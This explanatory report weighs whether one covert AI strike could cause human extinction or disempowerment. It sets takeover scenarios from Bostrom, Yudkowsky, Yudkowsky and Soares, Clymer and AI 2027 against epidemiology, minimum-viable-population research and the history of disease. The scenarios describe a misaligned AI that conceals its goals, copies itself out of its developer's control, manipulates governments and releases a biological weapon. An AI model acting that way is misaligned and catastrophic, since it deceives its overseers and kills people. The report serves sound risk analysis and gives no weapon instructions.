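# Could a single covert strike kill or disable all of humanity?

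## What is being claimed, and who claims it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take control of humanity's future away from humans. Writers on AI safety have imagined several ways this could happen. Firms and governments might hand over decisions one by one until nobody can take them back, or machines might win an open war. Some accounts end with a covert strike, an attack that an AI prepares in secret and that succeeds before its victims can respond. In these accounts the AI usually spreads a disease, but occasionally it sabotages infrastructure, leaving nobody able to resist.

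The AI in such accounts is normally misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and usually superintelligent, meaning it far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists today. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide for general readers from September 2026, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, though it also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

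The strongest form of the covert-strike claim is that an AI with almost no physical power could defeat humanity with one hidden attack. The attack would supposedly require few people, little equipment and no industrial base that others would notice. By contrast, *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes blog post, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still win by outnumbering people and commanding more resources. Beating humanity by force in this way would require robots, factories and power stations, and people would have some chance of seeing the AIs acquire them. If the covert-strike claim is right, watching for robot armies or AI-run factories would give no warning, and the danger would begin as soon as an AI was capable enough to plan the attack.

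### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

To "defeat humanity" can mean several things. Axios observes that people who talk about "doom" from AI sometimes mean literal extinction and sometimes the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper from October of that year, pull these apart. Their scheme gives four outcomes:

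- Human extinction: no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. (Some forecasting surveys use a looser threshold of fewer than 5,000 living people.)
- Irreversible collapse: humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over their future, along with any realistic means of regaining it.
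- Recoverable catastrophe: a disaster, possibly an enormous one, after which humans survive and still have, or can rebuild, both a viable civilisation and a say in where it goes.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. An attack that killed nine people in ten would leave roughly 800 million, scattered over every inhabited continent and dependent on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who claims that such an attack would cause extinction has to identify a further process that would eliminate the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a population too small or too scattered to reproduce is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will go extinct requires further assumptions about biology and the technology still available.

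Collapse likewise differs from irreversible collapse. Societies that have not recovered after fifty years, or even two hundred, may still recover later, so long disruption does not prove that a collapse is permanent. Showing that it is permanent requires a reason why societies could not rebuild. Disempowerment differs even more, because it can happen without a disaster if people delegate so much to machines that they can no longer take it back.

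Sienicki and Sienicki express part of this as a sum of probabilities. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, and let E be the event that humanity ends in at least one of the three permanent outcomes. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where Q is the probability that humanity, given the catastrophe, avoids all three. The last term covers slow routes such as gradual disempowerment, on which a covert strike has no bearing. Some invented figures show how much depends on Q. If the catastrophe has a probability of 10% and Q is 95%, the first term comes to 0.5%. If Q is only 50%, it comes to 5%. Two people can thus agree completely about the odds of a devastating attack and differ tenfold about the odds of a permanent result.

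The paper does not estimate Q or any other quantity, and its framework separates claims without providing evidence for or against them. The framework is useful here because it shows that the covert-strike argument depends mainly on whether survivors could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a chain that runs from a hazardous AI process through real-world effects, wide propagation, failed intervention and civilisation-scale catastrophe to a failure of preservation or recovery, and only then to a permanent outcome. A sudden, secret attack would be frightening because it would combine the early links into one event, but it would not by itself determine whether survivors recover.

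### What the AI already controls when it strikes

The basic idea goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI takeover with a covert phase and an overt one. In the covert phase, the AI conceals its aims and gathers strength. The overt phase begins when it no longer needs secrecy, and may open with a strike that eliminates the human species. Bostrom did not specify how much strength the AI would need. Later writers have given very different answers, and those differences matter more for this report's question than the choice of weapon.

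*AGI Ruin* describes the scenario in which the AI starts with the fewest resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2022, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he founded, hosts it on its website. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently powerful mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI has little more than an internet connection and the help of a person who does not know what they are helping. It gives no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain that its first open move will win. Then everyone dies more or less at once. Yudkowsky is so sure of this that he would take any survivors as proof that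 somebody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

This is the strong claim in pure form. The word "sufficiently" makes it hard to test, because if an AI tried this and failed, a defender could always reply that it had not been powerful enough. The claim becomes informative only with some account of how much capability is sufficient and whether an AI would reach that level before it acquired power in more visible ways. The attack in Yudkowsky's example also relies on a manufacturing technology that the AI invents and that nobody has built. This technology both delivers the attack and frees the AI from human industry, so the AI of *AGI Ruin* still has an industrial base, but one too small and too new for anybody to notice. Yudkowsky argues that known physics permits such a technology and that his example is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A reader who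 doubts that a hidden project could develop the technology has much less reason to accept the strong claim.

Estimates of how confident the claim's proponents are rely partly on guesswork. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a review of a later book by Yudkowsky, describes MIRI as cagey about how likely it thinks AI is to wipe out humanity, and puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99%. That figure covers every route by which AI might do so, and doesn't show how likely a single strike is to succeed.

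That later book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its middle part tells the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable has stolen a copy of itself before it attacks and runs it in secret on 2,000 specialised processors. Other copies work inside large companies and talk to the public, and Sable has money, human helpers and some influence over rival AI projects. It still needs people to keep its hardware running, so it deliberately limits the attack. An epidemic kills about a tenth of humanity within six months and leaves the rest relying on Sable for treatment. Resistance to automation disappears because so many workers have died, and robots gradually take over their jobs as further deaths follow.

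Extinction comes later, after Sable has redesigned itself into a superintelligence, about three years after its escape. It may then kill the remaining humans outright, or they may die as a side effect of what it does to the planet. So in the most widely known presentation of MIRI's view, no single strike is decisive. The epidemic leaves humanity weaker and dependent, and the survivors spend years keeping the machines running.

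Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they chose a gradual plot because they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They add that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent at once, which would have let the story skip the whole middle stage. It would therefore be unfair to cite the plot as an admission that a faster attack must fail. But the plot doesn't support the claim that a faster attack would work, either. The argument for that claim is in *AGI Ruin*, and it depends on technology that has not been built.

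In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, a more physical contest follows the strike. The AI attacks early, when humans still outnumber robots a million to one, and in that respect Clymer comes closer to the strong claim than Yudkowsky and Soares do. But the AI has prepared extensively. It secretly controls its developer's data centres and runs in those of several governments. It has hidden computing power equivalent to about 10,000 advanced chips, human recruits, and bases on every major continent that hold manufacturing machinery and weapons. It has also tricked the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range conventional missiles.

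The AI does all this because, in Clymer's words, the weapon alone "would not guarantee victory". Parts of the armed forces would survive and might destroy the AI's young industry before it could grow. In the fighting that follows, some governments surrender in exchange for protection from the disease, others strike back, and for a while the AI seems to be losing. After about half a year, 3% of the world's population is alive, or some 240 million people at today's numbers. The AI's human soldiers collect survivors, and people work under its direction until robots can replace them. The story ends with the remaining people living in comfortable enclosures, with no say over anything outside. This is permanent disempowerment, as defined above, reached through mass death. Humanity does not go extinct, because the AI chooses not to kill the survivors, although by then it could. Clymer says that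 the story is not a prediction and that his guesses about what a superintelligence would do are "probably wildly off".

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, gives its AI the most power before it strikes. In "Race", one of its two endings, a leading American AI company continues despite signs that its system is working against it. The AI becomes a trusted adviser to officials and the armed forces. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly attempt an open coup, but that would be risky because people could still "pull the plug", so it keeps working through existing institutions. A year later, factories under its direction produce a million robots a month. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones that governments set aside for it and spread over large parts of the ocean, and people generally understand that they would lose any fight.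 The AI does not release its biological weapons until mid-2030. Most people die within hours, and its machines kill the few survivors.

This is probably the covert strike that most readers have in mind. The attack is hidden from its victims, but by then the AI has captured governments and the media, runs its own economy, and has robots everywhere to deal with survivors. In the summary published beside the AI 2027 scenario, the AI releases a weapon "killing all humans", whereas in the full text some people survive the weapon and other machines kill them. Even in the summary, the attack comes after the AI has "a sufficient number of robots". In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the young robot economy depends on shipments from the human economy and on human mines. An AI that struck at that stage would have cut off its own supplies.

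In the Race ending, the AI has already won in every practical sense before it removes an obstacle, so the story does not show that a strike alone would suffice. It also does not show that an earlier strike would have failed, because the AI waits unusually long to be as certain as possible of success. A more impatient or more threatened system might accept worse odds. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) doubts that a biological attack would annihilate humanity so cleanly, even after such long preparation.

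These works are an essay and several pieces of fiction, not evidence in the way that an experiment or a historical record is, and most of their writers are frank about it. In *Resources for Part II*, also on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path becomes very improbable after only a few specific choices. They argue that the outcome can be easier to foresee than the route. The book compares humanity to somebody playing chess against Stockfish, a program so much stronger than any human that one can predict it will win without being able to predict its moves.

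The comparison with Stockfish gives some support to the claim that a much more capable opponent would win a long struggle, but less to the claim that it could win with a single strike. Stockfish wins over many moves, with full information and pieces that always go where it sends them, and the winner of a chess game does not need food, electricity or spare parts from the loser to survive. Whether a first strike could leave everyone dead or helpless depends on diseases, distances, shelters and power supplies, which still have to be examined even though greater intelligence may change the answer.

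### Conditions for a decisive strike

For one covert strike to give an AI victory, without a large industrial base behind it, five things have to be true together.

1. Reach: the attack affects everyone, or everyone whose survival would matter for the outcome in question, including people in remote or sheltered places.
2. Lethality or incapacity: nearly all the people it reaches die, or become unable to act for as long as the attacker needs.
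3. Secrecy: nobody recognises the preparations, or the attack once it is under way, early enough to protect large numbers of people.
4. No effective resistance: the survivors cannot learn what happened, organise, and stop or seriously hinder the attacker.
5. An attacker that survives: the AI keeps running when the people who operate its power supply and repair its hardware are dead or incapacitated.

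The five conditions are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Doing that with 50% for each would yield about 3% and make the claim look weak. But an AI able to conceal years of preparation would probably also be better than average at meeting the other four conditions, so its success at one should raise the estimate for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this kind of universal multiplication for a similar reason. Some of the conditions also conflict, which lowers the combined probability. An attack that spreads more widely gives more people a chance to notice it, and an AI that builds enough machinery to outlive its human maintainers has a larger footprint.

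The conditions also matter to different degrees for extinction and disempowerment. Extinction requires the greatest reach, because a few thousand overlooked people are enough to prevent it, at least for a time. Disempowerment is possible with a great many survivors, as in Clymer's story, provided that they cannot resist and that the AI is still there to rule them. Extinction does not require the fifth condition, because an AI could in principle kill everyone and then stop running when the electricity failed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raises this possibility as an objection to Yudkowsky's picture of everybody falling dead at once. It argues that both sides of a conflict can lose, and that if all humans died in something like the present economy, the AI would probably doom itself as well, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts.

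## How many people would survive an attack that kills almost everyone it reaches?

A simple sum connects reach and lethality to the number of people left alive. The survivors of any attack are the people it misses plus the people it reaches who live. If N is the world's population, u the share of people the attack misses, and f the share of those it reaches who die, then

survivors = N × u + N × (1 − u) × (1 − f)

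For a disease, 1 − u is the attack rate (the share of the population that becomes infected), and f is the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die).

A disease that infected all 8.3 billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 830,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, does much the same calculation in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and adds that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If the same disease missed 1% of the population, about 84 million people would be left, of whom 83 million were never infected and some 820,000 survived infection.

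| Share of infected people who die | Nobody missed | 0.01% missed | 1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | 831 million | 905 million |
| 99% | 83 million | 84 million | 165 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 1.7 million | 84 million |
| 100% | 0 | 830,000 | 83 million |

In the top row, the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how lethal the disease is, but near the bottom it depends mostly on how many people the disease misses. If the disease misses 1% of people, lowering the survival rate among those infected from one in 10,000 to one in a million would reduce the number of survivors only from 83.8 million to 83.0 million. Halving the number of people missed would reduce it by more than 41 million.

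The formula treats reach and lethality alike. When the share of people the attack misses (u) and the share of infected people who survive (1 − f) are both small, the number of survivors is roughly N × (u + 1 − f), and the larger share accounts for most of them. Reach matters more at this extreme only if the attack is more likely to miss 1% or 0.1% of humanity than to leave that share of infected people alive. That seems a safe assumption for an attack that kills 99.99% of those it infects, though partial immunity might keep a real disease from being that deadly.

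For humanity to go extinct, the share of people the attack misses and the share of those reached who survive must both be almost zero. Some forecasting surveys use a looser threshold of fewer than 5,000 people alive, but even that allows only about one survivor in every 1.7 million people. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

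### Why epidemics end before they infect everyone

The figure of 1% was only an example. Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how many people a contagious disease would miss if nobody did anything to avoid it. Let s be the share of the population that never catches the disease, and let R be the average number of people each case infects at the start, when everyone is still susceptible. By the end, a share 1 − s has caught it. Each of those people had, on average, R contacts close enough to pass it on, so if contacts fall at random, the average person was exposed R(1 − s) times. Some people were exposed more often than that and some not at all. The rules of probability give the share with no exposures as

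s = exp(−R(1 − s))

This is the final-size equation. Because s appears on both sides, it is easiest to solve by guessing and correcting. For R = 3, a guess of 5% on the right-hand side gives 5.8% on the left. Putting 5.8% back in gives 5.9%, and the answer settles just under 6%. For R = 5, it is about 0.7%. In a world of 8.3 billion, roughly 490 million people would never catch the disease in the first case and 58 million in the second. They escape because, as more people recover or die, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch it, and the disease eventually stops spreading.

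The equation applies more widely than its derivation suggests. *On the spread of epidemics in a closed heterogeneous population* (2008) reports that it holds under a variety of conditions, and *Final size and convergence rate for an epidemic in heterogeneous population* (2020) describes how modellers extended the idea to diseases with several infectious stages and to populations spread over space. But its simple form assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is false.

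Uneven contact usually leaves more people uninfected. Suppose R = 3 again, but half the population has half the average number of contacts and the other half has one and a half times the average. The disease spreads faster at first, with each early case infecting 3.75 others, because sociable people are more likely both to catch it and to pass it on. Yet about 13% of the population escapes infection, more than twice the share in the uniform case. Nearly all of the sociable half catch the disease, but a quarter of the less sociable half never do. A similar result holds when people differ in how easily they become infected. For a fixed average susceptibility, *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible, a finding that dates back to the 1980s.

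"Usually" is needed because the result depends on what the two populations have in common. The 2026 proof gives them the same average susceptibility. If they are matched differently, the uniform population can have the smaller epidemic. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) shows that uneven contact always raises R when average contact stays the same. This matters most for a weakly contagious disease. If R is 0.9 in a uniform population, the outbreak dies out, but the uneven contacts in the example above raise R to about 1.1 and an epidemic follows. The title of *Heterogeneity can markedly increase final outbreak size in the SIR model* (2023) states an effect in the same direction. For the highly contagious diseases that matter here, people with few contacts are the most likely to escape, and variation generally adds to their number.

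A deliberate attack might not fit the equation. The model starts with a negligible number of infections, lets the disease spread only from person to person, and keeps its properties fixed until it burns out. An attacker would have no reason to keep to those limits, and ignoring them would leave fewer people uninfected than the equation predicts. But the model could also underestimate how many escape, because it assumes that people go on meeting at the usual rate while most of those around them die. Real people would stay at home, close borders or flee. The model also treats everyone as part of one connected population, which leaves out communities the disease might never enter. The 6% and 0.7% are best read as the share of people who would escape a natural epidemic in a passive, well-mixed world, not as a minimum for the number of survivors.

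### How few people could continue the species

Conservation biologists ask a similar question about animals. *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines* (Green, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the minimum viable population as the number of individuals at which a small, stable population has only an acceptable risk of dying out over a stated period. The definition doesn't specify the acceptable risk or the length of the period, and published figures differ largely because researchers choose different values for them.

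Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) fitted models to long-term counts of 1,198 species and calculated how many individuals each would need for a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. The median was 1,377. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* uses a much stricter test, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, in simulations of 102 species that allow for catastrophes and inbreeding. Its median was 5,816 adults. For humans, 40 generations is about a thousand years, ten times the period in the first study.

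Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, collected published estimates for 212 species and converted each to the population needed for a 99% chance of surviving 40 generations. The median was 4,169. In their conversion formula, raising the required chance of survival from 90% to 99% multiplies an estimate by about 8.6. Adding inbreeding to a model that ignored it multiplies the estimate by 3.4, and adding catastrophes multiplies it by 1.5. These multipliers are rough, since differences in method explained only about 6% of the variation between estimates.

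The result encouraged talk of 5,000 adults as a general conservation target. Flather, Hayward and colleagues re-examined the case in *Minimum viable populations* (2011) and found that neither data nor theory supported one number for all species. In a further exchange that year, Flather and colleagues stressed that the standardised estimates were very uncertain even for populations of the same species. In *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011), Brook, Traill and two co-authors conceded that the figure varies substantially and that there is no obvious threshold, but thought it unwise to ignore the concept for that reason.

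So there is no good basis for saying that humanity needs 5,000 people, or 1,377, because none of these medians is an estimate for humans. Humans can store food, treat the sick and plan marriages between distant groups, but they also take nearly two decades to raise a child. A group smaller than the minimum viable population could still survive, though its chances are worse, especially if it stays small. If 500 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would number 5,000 after about 230 years, and the risks of being few would fade as they grew.

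Inbreeding could also harm a small group of survivors. The harm depends on the group's effective population size, which is usually smaller than its head count because some people have no children and some have many more than others. *Does source population size affect performance in new environments?*, an analysis of plants and salmon-like fish, cites an effective size of 50 as the level below which inbreeding becomes damaging. A founding group would need more than 50 people to meet that standard.

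The dispute among biologists matters little for a covert strike. An attack would have to kill 99.99993% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,816 people, and 99.99998% to leave fewer than 1,377. Killing 99.99% would leave 830,000 people alive, far more than either number.

### Did human ancestors ever come this close?

Direct evidence about people would be better than medians for other species, and one genetic study seemed to provide some. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed that few for some 117,000 years, or close to 5,000 generations. If this is right, a human-like population with far fewer breeding adults than the median of 5,816 survived for more than a hundred times as long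 as the conservation biologists' harder test requires.

The inference rests on the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants appear once in a sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Population growth and decline affect this tally, so the team's software, FitCoal, searches for the population history that best explains it. But quite different histories can produce almost the same tally.

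Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested that weakness. They constructed an artificial history with only a mild decline, whose spectrum closely matched that of the proposed bottleneck. Two other programs recovered the mild decline from data simulated under this history, but FitCoal inferred a sharp crash that was not in it. Deng, Nielsen and Song also thought it odd that the original study had found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others, since all these groups shared the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that simpler histories fitted the real spectrum substantially better.

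The original team still defends its result. In *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues used ten billion simulations to compare FitCoal with mushi, the program that Deng and his co-authors used to construct their artificial history. FitCoal calculated the expected spectrum more accurately, and it recovered a bottleneck from simulated data that contained one, while mushi missed it. The team also points to fossil and climate evidence from the period. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), reports that the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

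If the new analysis holds up, that reply answers the complaint about Africa, but it only partly answers the main criticism. Even if FitCoal always detects a real population crash, it may also report crashes that never happened, as its critics charged. Gutenkunst (2026), in *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, identifies a deeper problem. FitCoal assumes that human ancestors formed a single, freely mixing population, but the evidence increasingly suggests several populations that separated and interbred. Gutenkunst also notes that a recent analysis using more features of the genome found little support for a dramatic ancient crash.

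The bottleneck is too doubtful to prove that about 1,300 breeding adults are enough. Even if it happened, it would show only that one population survived at that size, and any that died out left no descendants to sequence. The survivors would also have been foragers who already knew how to live without farms, hospitals or power stations.

### Where the survivors are, and what happens to them next

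The prospects of 5,000 survivors would depend on how they were distributed. On one island, they could find partners, share skills and look after each other's children from the first day. If they were scattered evenly through today's population, a city of ten million would have about six of them, some too old or too young to have children, and a town of 50,000 would probably have none. The minimum viable population applies to groups whose members can meet and breed, so for scattered survivors the size of each connected group is more informative than the world total.

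Whether the species continues depends partly on how people survive. Those who live through an infection, or happen to avoid it in a crowded city, would tend to be scattered, while an isolated community that the disease never enters would keep its families and working habits intact. If 830,000 scattered people survived, they would be only one in 10,000 of today's population, or about a thousand in a city of ten million. But they would have roads, vehicles and perhaps radios to help them find one another, and they would not all be exposed to the same storm or failed harvest, as 5,000 people on an island would be.

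The sum at the start of this section also counts only deaths in the strike itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an argument by the astronomer Martin Rees that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies broke down. People who depend on insulin or dialysis would die early, and others would die later from hunger, dirty water or untreated injuries. If 90% of the 830,000 survivors died this way, 83,000 would remain. A 99% loss would leave 8,300, and whether the species lasted could then depend on how they were distributed. If the strike left 84 million survivors, a 99% loss would still leave 840,000.

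Later deaths would also be slower. Someone who will starve next winter can still work, organise or fight this month, which matters if the attacker needs all resistance to end at once. Hunger would also be uneven. If a city's shops hold three days' food for its normal population and one person in 10,000 survives, each survivor has more than eighty years' supply, although most of it would spoil long before then. A remote town that the disease missed could run short within weeks if it brings in its food by ship.

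## Has disease ever wiped out a whole population?

No epidemic in recorded history has killed anything like 99.99% of the people it could reach. The Americas came closest, after Europeans arrived in 1492. Koch, Brierley and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates and concluded that about 60.5 million people lived there before contact (*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, 2019). A century later, the population had fallen by roughly 90%, to about 6 million.

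Both numbers are uncertain. Epidemics often travelled ahead of the Europeans, so no colonial official counted the population before it fell. Historians have to work backwards from tribute records, army sizes and the remains of houses. For the island of Hispaniola, scholars using the same eyewitness report have estimated populations from 60,000 to 8 million. The middle half of Koch and colleagues' estimates runs from 45 to 78 million for the starting population and from 87% to 92% for the loss.

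The 90% is also the net result of many epidemics over several generations, not a fatality rate. Averaged over a century, it is a decline of about 2.3% a year. Koch and colleagues attribute the loss to epidemics, but *How Colonization's Death Toll May Have Affected Earth's Climate* (Pruitt 2019), an article about their study, also lists warfare, slavery and other brutality. Conquest probably made the diseases deadlier too, since people driven off their land have less to eat and fewer relatives to nurse them. With average losses that high, some communities very likely disappeared, but the indigenous peoples of the Americas as a whole survived.

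The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, was much faster. Many historians believe it killed half of Europe's people, roughly 50 million, in about five years. That figure comes largely from a few well-documented regions. In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (2022), Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues tested whether it holds elsewhere. They reasoned that if half the farm workers in a region had died, its cereal fields would have shrunk and forest would have grown back, so they compared pollen from before and after the plague in 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, and in parts of Ireland and Iberia.

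Pollen measures farming, so it can't give a death toll, and the team had too little data to cover the Low Countries or central and northern England. Written records break down when deaths peak. In Hainaut, in the southern Low Countries, the surviving death accounts begin only in June 1349, and a local official seems to have died or fled while keeping them. *The 'light touch' of the Black Death in the Southern Netherlands* therefore treats those counts as a minimum. Even so, the plague's severity clearly varied widely from place to place. Izdebski and colleagues think trade, climate, living conditions and people's health all affected the toll, but they consider a link with the famines of the preceding decades unproven.

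The 1918 influenza spread more widely but killed a much smaller share of the people it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh collected estimates ranging from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or 1 to 5% of the world's population. The pandemic began in the last year of the First World War, when armies were moving across continents and many civilians were short of food, so the war contributed to some of those deaths. A few islands escaped the disease entirely.

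Based on this record, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work that describes how one could be. He does think disease could contribute to extinction in combination with other disasters.

Human history is limited evidence here, because an epidemic that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Animals are a useful check, since people can observe the extinction of another species.

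### Species that disappeared and species that did not

Infectious disease contributed to 31 of 833 known extinctions of animals and plants, or 3.7%, according to a count cited in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024). McCallum and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because a disease can leave little trace once its victims are gone and often acts alongside other causes. One of the few unequivocal cases is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail whose last known members died of an infection in London Zoo, though something else had already eliminated the species in the wild.

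The best-supported case in mammals comes from Christmas Island, an isolated island of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. In 1887, visitors described its two native rat species as abundant. Black rats probably came ashore from a ship in 1899. People soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and by 1908 both native species were apparently extinct. A parasitologist who worked on the island suspected that a blood parasite carried by the black rats' fleas had killed them.

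A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, looked for the parasite's DNA in 21 museum specimens. They found it in six of the 18 rats collected after the black rats arrived and in none of the three collected earlier. This fits the idea that black rats brought the parasite, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the six infected animals were native rats, and two laboratories confirmed the infection in just one of them. The three earlier specimens all belonged to the other native species. Nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to either species. Black rats might instead have eaten or outcompeted the native rats. However, they have lived beside another rat species on several Pacific islands without eliminating it, and Christmas Island's native shrew survived until at least 1985. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment,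 and Extinction* (2013) nonetheless calls this the only study to meet proper criteria for naming disease as the primary cause of any mammal's extinction.

Amphibians provide many more cases. People spread chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease, around the world through the amphibian trade. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) linked it to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, about 6.5% of those known. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. On the Caribbean island of Dominica, a large frog called the mountain chicken lost over 85% of its population in less than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

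The total of 501 is in dispute. Many of the species declined before researchers discovered the fungus in 1998, so Scheele and colleagues often had to infer the cause from the pattern of deaths. In a published comment, Lambert and Womack (2020) call the data and methods deficient and say that the number of affected species remains unknown. Researchers have also rediscovered some harlequin frogs that had been presumed extinct. Both sides accept that the disease is a serious threat to amphibians, but they disagree about how many species it has damaged.

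Disease also seemed likely to wipe out the Tasmanian devil. In 1996, photographs from north-eastern Tasmania showed devils with large facial tumours caused by a cancer that spreads between devils. Within ten years the disease was present across more than half of the species' range, and *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (McCallum and Jones, 2006) described concern that the devil might become extinct. *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* (Epstein, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reported that the disease was almost always fatal and had reduced the species by more than 80% in under 20 years. Models had predicted extinction, but devils were still living where the disease had been present longest.

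The transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils remains nearly 100% lethal and has spread through most of Tasmania, but *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) describes a species that persists despite it. Several newer models based on long-term monitoring also suggest that extinction is unlikely. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (2023) adds that the species is still under threat, partly because nobody knows how well it can survive at such low numbers.

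Something broadly similar happened to rabbits in Australia. In 1950 the authorities released the myxomatosis virus to reduce the rabbit population. The first outbreaks killed nearly every rabbit that caught the disease, but enough survived to breed. Their descendants were more resistant, and milder strains of the virus became common.

### Range, numbers and other hosts

In the simplest models, a disease that depends on one host species dies out once that host becomes too sparse to sustain it, much as an ordinary epidemic ends before infecting everyone. McCallum and colleagues explain that this safeguard can fail when another species carries the infection without much harm, because the carrier keeps exposing the vulnerable species however rare that species becomes. The safeguard can also fail when a population is already so small that a few chance deaths can wipe it out.

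The native rats of Christmas Island lived on one small island, and the black rats that brought the parasite mostly survived it. Many of the worst-hit frogs also share their ponds and streams with species that tolerate the fungus.

A wide range helps a species survive disease because conditions differ from place to place. Scheele and colleagues found that amphibians living over large areas or a broad span of altitudes declined less severely. They suggest that such species are more likely to have some habitat that doesn't suit the fungus, though they note that biologists can also confirm a disappearance more easily when a species lives in a small area. Hawaii is a clearer example. At least 12 of its land bird species disappeared around 1900, about when scientists first detected avian malaria there, and several surviving species now live only on high ground, where it is too cold for malaria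 to spread.

However, Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in only 60 of the 292 surviving species whose population trends were known, and these were usually a small increase in a single population. An otherwise average species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovering.

Humans are more widespread and numerous than the species that disease has eliminated, many of which lived in one small area. But the third risk factor does apply to humans, because they share some infections with other animals. Plague, for example, persists in wild rodents and returned to Europe repeatedly after the Black Death, but it never came close to eliminating Europe's population.

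### Partial immunity

An infection rarely affects all individuals equally. Some have had a related infection before, so their immune systems respond faster. Others are younger or better fed, or have inherited helpful gene variants. Partial immunity is resistance, inherited or acquired, that lets some individuals survive an infection or avoid illness. It is one reason why a disease that kills 99% of those infected is easier to imagine than one that kills everyone.

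Inherited resistance can spread quickly after a severe epidemic, because survivors are the only parents left. Suppose 1% of a population carries a trait that gives them a 50% chance of surviving a certain disease, while everyone else has a 1% chance. If everyone catches it, about 1.5% of the population survives, and a third of those survivors carry the trait. If the same proportion of their children inherit it and everyone catches the disease again, about 17% survive the second epidemic, nearly all of them carriers. The numbers are invented and real inheritance is messier, but the example shows why a second epidemic of the same disease is often much less deadly.

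Tasmanian devils seem to have evolved in response to disease. *The devil is in the details* (2018), a review of the genetic evidence, reports strong support for evolution in as few as four generations, in regions of the genome that contain genes related to immunity and cancer. The useful variants appear to have been present before the disease arrived, so the devils didn't have to wait for new mutations. This is striking because devils have very little genetic diversity. Frogs exposed to the chytrid fungus and Hawaiian birds exposed to malaria have also evolved in response.

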